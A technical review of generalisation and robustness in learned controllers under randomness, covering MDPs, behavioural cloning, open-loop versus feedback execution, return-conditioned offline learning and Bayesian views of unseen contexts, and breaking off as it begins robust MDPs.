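# Generalisation and Robustness in Learned Controllers for Stochastic Environments

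## Learned controllers, feedback and sources of randomness

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands for it. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room and switches the boiler on or off. Control engineers traditionally work out such rules by hand from equations that describe the system. For a learned controller, a training procedure instead uses data to adjust the numbers inside a program, usually a neural network, until the program's commands produce good results or match those of a skilled human operator. Machine-learning researchers call such a controller a policy. Learned policies fly drones, play video games and make legged robots walk.

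It is difficult to train a policy under one set of conditions and have it work under another. Even in the same room, no two runs are exactly the same.

### The control loop

A wheeled robot with one arm has to carry a cup of water from a kitchen counter to a table across the room. The state of the robot and its surroundings includes the robot's position and speed, the angle of its arm, the movement of the water and the positions of the chairs. The robot receives only an observation of this state, here a camera image and readings from sensors in its wheels and joints. The policy uses the observation to compute an action, here a set of motor commands. As the robot moves and the water sloshes, the state changes and the cycle repeats, perhaps fifty times a second. The designer also assigns each step a number, the reward, which records how well things went, such as one point when the cup stands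 on the table and minus one for a spill. Control engineers call the environment the plant, and they minimise costs where machine learning researchers maximise rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ follows when the controller takes action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a distribution p₀ over starting states. One crossing of the room is an episode. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

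J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is an average over the randomness in the start, the transitions and the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends at each step. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. If the robot needs twenty seconds to reach the table, the point it earns there shrinks to 0.95²⁰⁰, or roughly 0.00004.

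"Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the earlier history adds no information about what happens next. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) write this as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, …, s₀, a₀) = p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. The robot's position alone does not satisfy this assumption, because its next position also depends on its speed. Position and speed together come much closer.

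Sensors rarely show the whole state. A partially observable MDP therefore adds an observation function, and Murphy's version keeps two kinds of noise apart:

sₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ, εₜ), oₜ₊₁ = O(sₜ₊₁, ηₜ₊₁)

ε represents randomness in how the environment changes, and η represents randomness in the sensor readings. Even without noise, an observation can be ambiguous. For example, a camera image of a door may match several places in the house, each requiring a different turn. In that case, the policy needs some memory of earlier observations.

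### Two ways to learn a policy

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore define reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error in a changing environment. The robot attempts the crossing many times, and the algorithm makes actions that led to higher returns more likely. Because early attempts are bad and real hardware is slow, fragile or expensive to run, much of this training takes place in a simulator. No simulator matches the real floor exactly. One common remedy, domain randomisation, sets the simulator's physical and visual properties at random in each episode, in the hope that the real properties will fall within the range sampled.

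Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy from demonstrations, without trial and error or a reward. A person steers the robot through, for example, a hundred crossings, and the recordings give pairs of states and actions. The policy is then fitted to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a work on robots that move among people, sets out the usual objectives. When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, training minimises the average of −log π(a | s), which penalises the policy for giving the demonstrator's choice a low probability. When the actions are continuous quantities such as motor speeds, training minimises the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. Neither formula includes the goal of the task, which is only implicit in the demonstrations.

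*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the method to Pomerleau's work in 1988 and says its best-known weakness is that expert recordings contain no states that result from the policy's own errors. If the demonstrator never let the cup tilt past ten degrees, the data contain no example of how to right it at twenty.

Park and Levine (2026) point out in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that behavioural cloning is nonetheless the main basis of large-scale robot control. Its most prominent products are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. A typical instruction is "move the cup next to the laptop on the desk" (*VLAMotor*, 2026). *VLAMotor* divides VLAs into monolithic models, in which one network maps images and words directly to motor commands, and hierarchical models, in which a planning component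 first breaks the task into basic actions. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes many recent designs as pairing a vision-language model, which processes the images and text, with a second network that produces the next 10 to 50 actions at once. The robot carries out these actions in order before the model processes a new image.

### Open-loop, closed-loop and partly open-loop execution

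Suppose an engineer records every motor command while a robot successfully carries a cup across a room to a table, then plays the recording back. This is open-loop execution, in which the sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … is fixed in advance. If the wheels skid on the third metre, the robot continues with the same commands and sets the cup down beside the table. In closed-loop execution, or feedback, the policy computes each action from the latest observation, so the next commands can correct the skid. Feedback therefore works better when chance pushes a system off its expected path.

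Policies that predict several actions at once lie between open-loop and closed-loop control. Park and Levine write such a policy as π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | sₜ), which takes one state and returns a sequence of k actions, called an action chunk. They call this "open-loop" control, noting that they mean partially open-loop. The chunk depends on an observation, but that observation becomes more out of date with each action. The number of actions the robot executes between observations is the execution horizon, which can be shorter than the chunk. For example, a policy may predict 25 actions, execute 10, then discard the rest and predict again. At 50 actions a second, a full chunk of 25 lasts half a second, and a child could step in front of the robot in that time.

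### Where the variation comes from

Variation enters the loop at several points, and five sources matter most. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for testing policies, classifies variation by where it enters, because a policy that withstands one kind may not withstand another.

| Source | When it varies | In the cup example |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting state | Once, at the start of an episode | The robot begins a few centimetres to the left of its usual spot |
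| Noise in the dynamics | At every step | A wheel slips, or the water sloshes differently after the same movement |
| Sensor noise | At every step, in the observation only | The camera puts the table's edge two centimetres from its true place |
| Delay | Constant, or changing from step to step | At half a metre per second, a lag of 0.2 seconds leaves the robot 10 cm beyond the place its image shows |
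| Context | Between episodes; fixed within each | The friction of the floor, the weight of the cup, the layout of the room |

Noise in the dynamics changes how a robot moves, while sensor noise directly affects only its measurements. Feedback helps correct for noise in the dynamics but can make the effects of sensor noise worse. A policy that reacts to every small fluctuation in its readings will jerk an arm carrying water and cause spills that would not otherwise have happened. Delay is a separate problem, because a correction that was right when the sensors took the reading can be wrong by the time the motors respond. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list delays in sensors, actuators and rewards among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems.

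*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), another test suite, adds a separate category for errors between the command and the motor, such as a wheel that turns slightly less than the policy commanded. In the MDP, these errors amount to one more kind of noise in the dynamics. The suite also separates random disturbances from adversarial ones. A random shove will usually come at a harmless moment, whereas an adversary would wait until the cup was full and the robot was turning.

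*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a contextual MDP as an MDP whose state is a pair (s, c). The context c is drawn from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode, and any transition that would change it has probability zero. A starting position also varies only between episodes, but the robot can drive away from it, whereas a slippery floor stays slippery for the whole episode. Depending on the problem, the context can alter the starting states, the dynamics, the observations or the reward. In Kirk and colleagues' example of self-driving cars, a new city changes where journeys begin, the weather changes what the cameras record, and the road surface changes how the car responds. In Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, the context is a number that determines the level. The standard protocol trains a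 policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full range.

Some real changes are neither noise nor context. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests tests in which the friction of a track rises over time or a leg motor occasionally stops responding. Rising friction is too persistent to average out like noise, but it doesn't stay fixed for an episode as a context must.

### Chance and ignorance

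A robot's designers may be unable to predict whether a wheel will slip because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because they lack knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both answers, but can settle only the second through study, by looking in a dictionary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that the boundary depends on the set-up, because extra information about each case can resolve what looked like chance. Slips that seem random when a robot has only a forward camera may be predictable if it also measures the dampness of the tiles.

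People often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, objects that this depends on which data. In Young's example, every training observation comes from one region and is a fair coin flip, while a hidden bit decides the outcome in a second region. Even a million observations from the first region reveal nothing about the bit, but a single observation from the second reveals it completely. Similarly, the robot may learn very little about a wet floor from ten thousand crossings of a dry one, but would learn a lot from a few wet crossings. Young therefore splits uncertainty into chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from elsewhere would remove. The third kind is a problem for learned controllers because a larger training set can appear to fix it without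 reducing it. It can even put a policy with perfect sensors in the same position as one that sees only part of the state.

### Generalisation, robustness, adaptation and safety

People often use these four words together to describe a good controller, sometimes as synonyms, but a controller can have any one of these properties without another.

Generalisation is good performance in contexts that did not occur in training. Kirk and colleagues measure it by the expected return over a set of test contexts, and sometimes also by the generalisation gap, which is the return in training minus the return in testing. The gap is misleading on its own, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly in both and has a gap of zero. The distance between the test and training contexts also matters. If the training floors had friction between 0.3 and 0.7, a test at 0.5 is interpolation and a test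 at 0.1 is extrapolation. A new combination of familiar conditions is an intermediate case, such as a heavy cup on tile when heavy cups appeared only on carpet in training. A robot that generalises well enough to deliver its cup in a hundred unfamiliar kitchens may still drop it the first time someone bumps its arm.

Robustness is performance that degrades little under disturbances or errors in the assumed model. A common formal version, which Chen and colleagues use, picks a set 𝒫 of possible transition functions and looks for the policy whose worst return over that set is highest:

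max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of J(π; P) )

Whether a controller counts as robust depends on what the designer includes in 𝒫. A robot that stays upright in its own kitchen under any shove of up to fifty newtons is robust to those shoves, but it may fail to generalise to a kitchen with a glass table.

Adaptation is a change in a controller's behaviour during use, in response to what it has observed. *Adaptive Control* (2024) contrasts robust controllers, which keep their parameters fixed and work as designed from the first instant, with adaptive ones, which retune themselves, and notes that engineers can combine the two. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025) distinguishes direct schemes, which adjust the controller from the system's behaviour, from indirect ones, which first estimate the system's properties and then recompute the controller. An indirect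 scheme on the cup robot would estimate the floor's friction over the first metre and choose its speed accordingly. If the robot spills the water during that metre, it is adaptive but not robust. A neural network with memory can do something similar within an episode while its weights stay fixed, and whether this counts as adaptation or ordinary feedback is partly a matter of convention.

Safety constraints are limits that the system should not cross, whatever the return. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) keeps them separate from the task's cost function and ranks them by strength: hard constraints always hold, probabilistic ones hold with a stated probability, and soft ones only discourage violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a probabilistic constraint that requires the state to stay inside a safe set for the whole episode with probability at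 least 1 − δ. A weaker alternative, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes as common in reinforcement learning, requires only that the expected total of a safety cost stay within a budget d.

The two definitions can disagree. Suppose each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, and the budget is an average of 1 per crossing. A robot that takes one unsafe step in every crossing meets the budget exactly, and so does a robot that takes 100 unsafe steps in one crossing out of 100 and none in the rest. Under the probabilistic definition, the first robot is never safe and the second is safe in 99 per cent of crossings. Neither definition requires the robot to be useful, so one that never leaves its charging dock counts as safe. Conversely, a robot that delivers every cup by barging past the people in the room can earn a full reward if the designer left those people out of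 the reward function.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study generalisation and robustness in several ways. A mathematical result covers every system that meets its assumptions, but it cannot establish that a particular robot does. Simulator experiments let researchers change only one factor, such as friction, over thousands of episodes. However, a simulator may leave out the effect that matters. Park and Levine observe that simulated tasks with scripted demonstrations often fail to show what happens with human demonstrations. Physical trials include real friction and delays, but they are usually few, and experimenters can seldom repeat them exactly or isolate one cause. Deployed systems run for far more hours, but in conditions their operators chose.

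One reproducible failure found by a deliberate search is enough to prove that a policy can fail. If the search finds none, there may still be failures that a different or longer search would find. Estimating how often the policy fails in ordinary use also requires knowing how likely the dangerous conditions are.

The strongest safety claims come from proofs. Some proofs use a certificate, a mathematical function whose checked properties prove that the controlled system stays safe or reaches its goal. Others use a safety filter, which checks each proposed action during use and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. Both kinds of guarantee apply only to a model of the system and a stated range of disturbances, so they no longer hold if, for example, a wet floor falls outside that range.

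## Mathematical results on fixed action sequences

A fixed action sequence is a policy whose action depends only on the time step. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2024) therefore describes open-loop control as a special case of closed-loop control. The best policy is never worse than the best fixed sequence, because the set of all policies includes every fixed sequence.

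For a single decision, this is a short inequality. Suppose the controller will receive a random observation o, and action a then earns R(a, o):

max over a of E[ R(a, o) ] ≤ E[ max over a of R(a, o) ]

The controller chooses its action before seeing o on the left side and after seeing o on the right. The difference is the value of feedback, which is zero if one action is best whatever o turns out to be, and positive otherwise. Over many steps, the best fixed sequence does as well as the best policy if some optimal policy takes the same action in every state it could be in at a given step. A deterministic system with a known starting state always meets this condition, because it can be in only one state at each step.

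### Forks in a path

Suppose a robot follows a path with ten forks. At each fork, the path continues left or right with equal probability, and the robot's camera shows which way when it arrives. A wrong turn ends the run. A policy that turns the way the camera shows succeeds every time. A fixed sequence of turns has a 1/2 chance of matching the path at each fork, so its chance of success over n forks is (1/2)ⁿ. For ten forks, this is 1 in 1,024.

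All 1,024 possible sequences have the same chance of success, so searching cannot find a better one. Replaying a successful run doesn't help either, because the next path is independent of the earlier one.

The value of feedback depends on whether the policy can observe the path and how much the path varies. If the camera fails, the policy has nothing to react to, and its chance of success also falls to 1 in 1,024. If each fork goes left nine times out of ten, the best fixed sequence is to turn left every time, which succeeds in about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) of runs. If the path never changes, one memorised sequence always works, so feedback adds nothing.

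### Errors that grow and errors that fade

Physical disturbances are more often small pushes than forks in a road. The simplest model of them has one number as its state:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x is a quantity that the controller should hold at zero, such as the tilt of a pole in degrees. The action u is a correction, and w is a random push, independent at each step, with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.1. The number a determines how an existing error changes if the controller does nothing. With a = 1.1, the tilt grows by 10 per cent per step, roughly like that of a pole balanced on its end. With a = 0.5, it halves at each step, like that of a pendulum hanging in oil.

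Let the system start at x = 0 and run a fixed sequence of actions. The sequence adds the same amounts in every run, so it can shift the average path but not the spread of runs around it. To find that spread, let V(t) be the variance of x at step t. Multiplying x by a multiplies its variance by a², and the new push adds σ²:

V(t+1) = a²V(t) + σ², with V(0) = 0

Applying this rule T times gives a geometric series:

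V(T) = σ²(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(T−1))) = σ²(a^(2T) − 1)/(a² − 1)

For a = 1.1 and T = 50, a^(2T) is about 13,781. The variance is therefore 0.01 × 13,780 / 0.21, or about 656, and the standard deviation is about 25.6, which is 256 times the size of a typical push.

If the controller observes x and applies u = −0.6x, the equation becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). The variance converges to the solution of V = 0.25V + 0.01, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.115. A system with a = 0.5 and no feedback obeys the same equation, so its standard deviation also converges to about 0.115.

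| Steps | a = 1.1, no feedback | a = 1, no feedback | a = 1.1 with u = −0.6x, or a = 0.5 with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.115 |
| 25 | 2.35 | 0.50 | 0.115 |
| 50 | 25.6 | 0.71 | 0.115 |

Randomness alone does not make a fixed sequence fail. The pushes are equally large in every column, but they cause lasting errors only where the dynamics preserve or amplify them. The case a = 1 resembles a wheeled robot drifting sideways on a flat floor, where old errors persist without growing. The fork is worse because a single wrong turn is permanent.

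Unstable dynamics can also make a fixed action sequence fail without any noise during the run. At a = 1.1, an error of 0.01 in the assumed starting state grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 over 50 steps, to about 1.17. But even the unstable system stays close to its expected path for a few steps, which is why a policy can often execute a short action chunk without new observations.

These results compare the best policy with the best sequence, but a badly chosen feedback rule can be worse than no feedback. Suppose the system with a = 0.5 has a poor sensor, whose readings equal x plus an error of standard deviation 1. A controller that treats the readings as exact and applies u = −0.5 times the reading cancels the old state but adds half the sensor error at every step, which raises the standard deviation of x from 0.115 to 0.51. The best policy for this system would give the readings almost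 no weight.

### When a fixed sequence is enough

Fixed sequences work in predictable systems. A program called the Brute scored well on deterministic Atari games by memorising button presses. Fixed sequences also work in systems whose own dynamics shrink errors. Eberhard and colleagues cite an electric stove that switches its power on and off in a fixed cycle without measuring the temperature. A pan that is too hot loses heat faster, so the error fades as it does when a = 0.5.

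Eberhard and colleagues developed methods for learning such sequences, which they call open-loop reinforcement learning. Their basic algorithm starts with an arbitrary sequence and repeats three steps:

1. Run the sequence in the real system or a simulator, and record the states it passes through.
2. Work backwards from the end of the run to compute, for each step, how much the return would change if the state at that step were slightly different.
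3. Use these values to compute how the return depends on each action, and adjust every action a little in the direction that raises it.

The backward calculation comes from Pontryagin's principle, a central result in the theory of open-loop optimal control. It uses the derivatives of the system's dynamics, which a learning algorithm must estimate, either from an approximate model or from runs with slightly altered actions. Eberhard and colleagues proved that if these estimates are accurate enough, the method still converges to a sequence that no small change can improve. The estimates must be most accurate for the last steps of a run, because the backward pass can amplify errors there at every earlier step.

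The first test was a simulated cart that has to swing a hanging pendulum upright within one second, divided into 100 steps. The methods solved this task without feedback, and one version did so with a considerably inaccurate model. The next tests used two simulated walking robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, whose starting states vary at random. Over 100 steps, the learned action sequences earned returns comparable to those of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns a closed-loop policy. The sequences also worked over 200 and 300 steps.

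This doesn't contradict the inequality, because soft actor-critic finds a good policy but not necessarily the best one. A sequence is also much easier to learn, because it needs one action per time step, whereas a policy needs an action for every state. Eberhard and colleagues attribute the success on longer runs to the two robots being stable along the paths they followed in training, so small differences at the start did not grow. The experiments included no random pushes during a run, so they are evidence only about random starting states.

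A fixed sequence can swing the same pendulum up but generally cannot keep it balanced there, because any small error grows. Eberhard and colleagues mention one exception, vibrational control, in which shaking the pivot up and down fast enough changes the dynamics so that errors fade. This makes the upright position stable without a sensor. For tasks such as playing Go or following a path under noise, they consider open-loop control either unworkable or effective only over very short periods. They expect that combining fixed sequences with feedback will eventually work best, as it often does in control engineering.

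### Certainty equivalence

There is a well-known result in control theory that can seem to suggest that designers may ignore noise. It concerns linear-quadratic control, in which the dynamics are linear, as in the equation for x above, and the cost is a sum of squares. Suppose each step costs x² + r·u², where r sets the price of large corrections. The lowest expected future cost from state x then has the form p·x² plus a constant, for some number p. At each step the controller chooses u to minimise the present cost plus the expected future cost:

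x² + r·u² + E[ p(ax + u + w)² ] = x² + r·u² + p(ax + u)² + pσ²

The noise appears only in the last term, pσ², which does not depend on u. It makes the task more expensive but does not change which action is best. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the optimal rule:

u = −[ pa / (r + p) ]·x, where p = 1 + a²rp / (r + p)

For a = 1.1 and r = 1.85, p is about 2.22 and the rule is u = −0.6x, the one used earlier. This rule is optimal whether σ is 0, 0.1 or 10. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, because the designer can work out the rule as if the future were certain.

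However, the controller must still apply the rule to the state it observes. Suppose the system starts at x = 1 and a designer uses the rule to calculate all the actions in advance, assuming no noise. The planned states are 1, 0.5, 0.25, … and the planned actions are −0.6, −0.3, −0.15, …. Without noise, replaying these actions gives the same result as using feedback. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of x reaches 25.6 after 50 steps of replay, but stays near 0.115 under the feedback rule.

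The difference in cost is just as large. When x starts at 0, the best fixed sequence is to do nothing, because any other sequence moves the average of x away from zero. Its expected cost over 50 steps is about 3,800, compared with about 1.1 for the feedback rule, so feedback removes almost all of the cost in this small problem.

If the sensors are also noisy and all the noise is Gaussian, the optimal controller applies the same rule to its best estimate of x. The result fails outside the linear-quadratic setting. For example, if larger motor commands produce larger random errors, the noise term depends on u and the best rule becomes more cautious. Noise also matters when a small change in state can make the outcome much worse. A robot that can drive perfectly straight may take the shortest route along the top of a staircase, but one whose wheels slip should stay farther from the edge.

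### Models that imitate lucky outcomes

A policy can observe every state and still handle randomness badly if its training credits actions for returns that were due to luck. This can happen in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns only from recorded episodes. One popular approach trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed. An operator then sets a high target return, and the network produces the actions that usually preceded such a return. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021, which uses the same kind of network as large language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such a model runs in a closed loop, because it subtracts each reward from the target before predicting the next action.

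The problem lies in what the network learns. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, showed that with unlimited data the resulting policy is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the requested return and β is the policy that produced the recordings. The formula favours actions that make a return of exactly g more likely, regardless of what those actions earn when they do not produce g.

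*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between a gamble that has a 1 per cent chance of paying 100 and an option that always pays 10. The gamble pays 1 on average. But every recorded episode with a return of 100 came from the gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 100 always chooses it and earns, on average, a tenth of what it could. If the recorded episodes were split evenly between the two options, copying the recorded behaviour would earn 5.5 on average.

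Asking for a more modest return does not always solve the problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, used an environment with three actions, which the recordings chose equally often. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The remaining action is also a gamble, but never pays exactly 1. Among the episodes that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the losing gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions, so it earns

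(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

on average, although a certain 1 was available. More data cannot help, because −0.17 is the result with unlimited data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a case in which no target return makes a model reliably choose the better action. One action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, but appears in only 10 per cent of the recordings. The other gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and appears in 90 per cent. Both actions therefore account for equally many successes, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. A model conditioned on a return of 1 chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, whereas always choosing the first action would earn 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the data, gives a lower average than 0.5.

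Paster and colleagues also proved a general condition. With a policy that remembers the whole episode and has unlimited data, a model reliably achieves a goal z if and only if

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal z reached)

In other words, learning that an episode reached the goal must give no information about how the environment's random events turned out. A return of 100 in Yang and colleagues' gamble fails this test because it shows that the gamble was won. Every goal passes in a deterministic environment because there are no random events.

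Near-determinism does not always ensure that a controller achieves the requested return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that, when each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the achieved return falls short of the requested return by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². Here ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual outcome, α is the share of recordings that achieved the requested return, and H is the number of steps. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and H = 10, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With H = 100, the bound is 120, which is uninformative because the highest possible return is 100.

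Paster and colleagues compared a Decision Transformer with two alternatives on this gamble and on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the recordings came from a player who used only that column and hoped for the mistake. The other game was a shortened version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The best possible average score is 1 in each task.

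| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-learning is an established offline method that estimates the average return of each action. Paster and colleagues proposed ESPER as a fix. It groups the recorded episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict the environment's random events. It then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains the model on those labels. In the gambling example, a group might contain all the episodes that took the same action, so the gamble that loses on average gets the label −2.5 even in episodes where it won. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5 per cent of the recordings to all five million frames did not improve the model trained on raw returns, but brought ESPER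 closer to its targets. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the grouping.

Yang and colleagues instead replace the return with a learned summary of the episode's future, and penalise the summary for containing information about random rewards or state changes. They then use a separate estimate of average return to choose which summary to request. On simulated robots with random errors added to their actions, this method generally outperformed the Decision Transformer, most clearly on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

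*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) extends the idea to games with opponents by training a Decision Transformer on the average return an action would earn against the strongest opponent. In one game, a risky action can yield a return of 15 but averages only 6 against that opponent, while a safe action always yields 8. An earlier method overvalued the risky action because it accounted for the strongest opponent but not for the probabilities of different outcomes. The tests cover only small artificial games.

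*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses these models' inability to combine the best parts of different recordings, but it does not deal with luck. At each step, the method requests the highest return that any recording achieved from the current state. In the choice between a gamble for 100 and a certain 10, it would still request the 100 that a recording achieved by luck.

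Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a policy that perfectly imitates successful episodes is never worse than the one that produced them, provided "success" means exactly what the designer wants to maximise. The improvement may be tiny, however. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and the recordings use them equally often, imitation raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, while always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5 per cent.

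To apply this to returns of different sizes, Russo labels each episode a success with a probability proportional to its return. In the choice between the gamble for 100 and a certain 10, an episode that earned 100 always counts as a success, and one that earned 10 counts a tenth of the time. If the recordings used both options equally, the certain 10 accounts for ten of every eleven successes. Imitating the successes earns about 9.2 on average, compared with 5.5 for the recordings and 1 for a model conditioned on a return of 100. Counting only returns above a threshold can speed up improvement, but Russo found that too high a threshold favours actions with volatile results over actions with good averages.

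## Mathematical results on robustness and unseen conditions

A policy that reacts to every observation can still fail if its designer was wrong about the system. The correction u = −0.6x held the tilting pole steady because the uncorrected tilt grew by only 10 per cent per step. If the real pole is shorter and its uncorrected tilt grows by 70 per cent per step, the tilt still grows by 10 per cent per step with the same correction, and the pole falls.

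The two main mathematical approaches to this problem are Bayesian and worst-case. The Bayesian approach gives each possible system a probability and looks for the policy with the best average result. The worst-case approach lists the possible systems without giving them probabilities, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

### Unseen contexts as hidden information

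*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) applies the Bayesian approach to contexts that did not occur in training. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of each enclosure. Looking through the windows works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. With enough practice, the robot reads every map of its training zoos correctly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5 per cent of them, it would do better to look through the windows.

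The map contains everything the robot needs, so the task is formally fully observed. But the robot's limited training prevents it from using that information, which affects its decisions in the same way as a missing sensor. Ghosh and colleagues model this as what they call an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the environment.

Let D be the training experience, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given that experience, that the true environment is M. Each episode begins with a random draw of M from P(M | D). M then stays fixed until the episode ends, and the policy observes the ordinary state s but never M. The value of a policy is

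J(π) = E[ J(π; M) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

If the probabilities assigned before training were right, this is the return the designer should expect in the true environment. Because M stays fixed, the result of one action is evidence about the results of later ones. The best policy therefore generally needs memory, even if the best policy for each M does not.

Ghosh and colleagues show this with a guessing game. The policy sees a picture of an item of clothing and names one of ten labels. If the guess is wrong, the policy loses 1 point and guesses again for the same picture. The episode ends after a right guess or twenty wrong ones. Suppose that after training the correct probabilities for a new picture are 64 per cent for a coat, 16 per cent each for a pullover and a shirt, and 4 per cent for a dress. Four policies would then make the following numbers of mistakes.

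| Policy | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Say "coat" every time | 7.2 |
| Guess at random every time, with the best fixed probabilities | 2.2 |
| Say "coat" first, then guess at random among the four | 1.4 |
| Say "coat", "pullover", "shirt", "dress" in that order | 0.6 |

The first policy is wrong 36 per cent of the time, and each time it makes all 20 mistakes. The last policy works by elimination and is the best possible, but it has to remember its earlier guesses. A policy without memory does best by guessing at random. If it names label y with probability π(y), it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average when y is correct, so it should minimise the sum of p(y)/π(y) over the labels, where p(y) is the probability that y is correct. The solution makes π(y) proportional to the square root of p(y), which here gives 44, 22, 22 and 11 per cent.

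Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed the label correctly at once or repeated the same wrong one until time ran out. Two variants did better, one by guessing at random after a first mistake and the other by process of elimination. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, so comparing their training scores would not have revealed the difference.

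A policy can be best in almost every possible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99 per cent of environments and −199 per step in the other 1 per cent. Averaged across environments, always taking the action gives −1 per step, taking it half the time gives −0.5, and doing nothing gives 0.

When the environment is unknown, the best action may not be the best one in any single environment. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and three actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 in one environment and −2 in the other, the second does the reverse, and the third always gives 0. A policy without memory should always take the third action, but a method that only combines the best policies for each environment would not find this policy.

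Exact probabilities over environments are infeasible to compute for tasks with camera images, so Ghosh and colleagues tested an approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on a different random resampling of the training levels, and penalises each for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, LEEP scored higher on new levels than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, in three games and equally well in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO ended up worse on new mazes than a random policy, but LEEP did not. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so the gain did not come only from using several policies. The test is still indirect, because LEEP's policies have no memory and four resamplings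 only crudely approximate all the environments that fit the data.

### The robust Markov decision process

The Bayesian approach needs a probability for every environment, which a designer may have no basis for choosing. Worst-case planning needs only a set of environments. Its starting point is the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the highest expected return from that state onwards:

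V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

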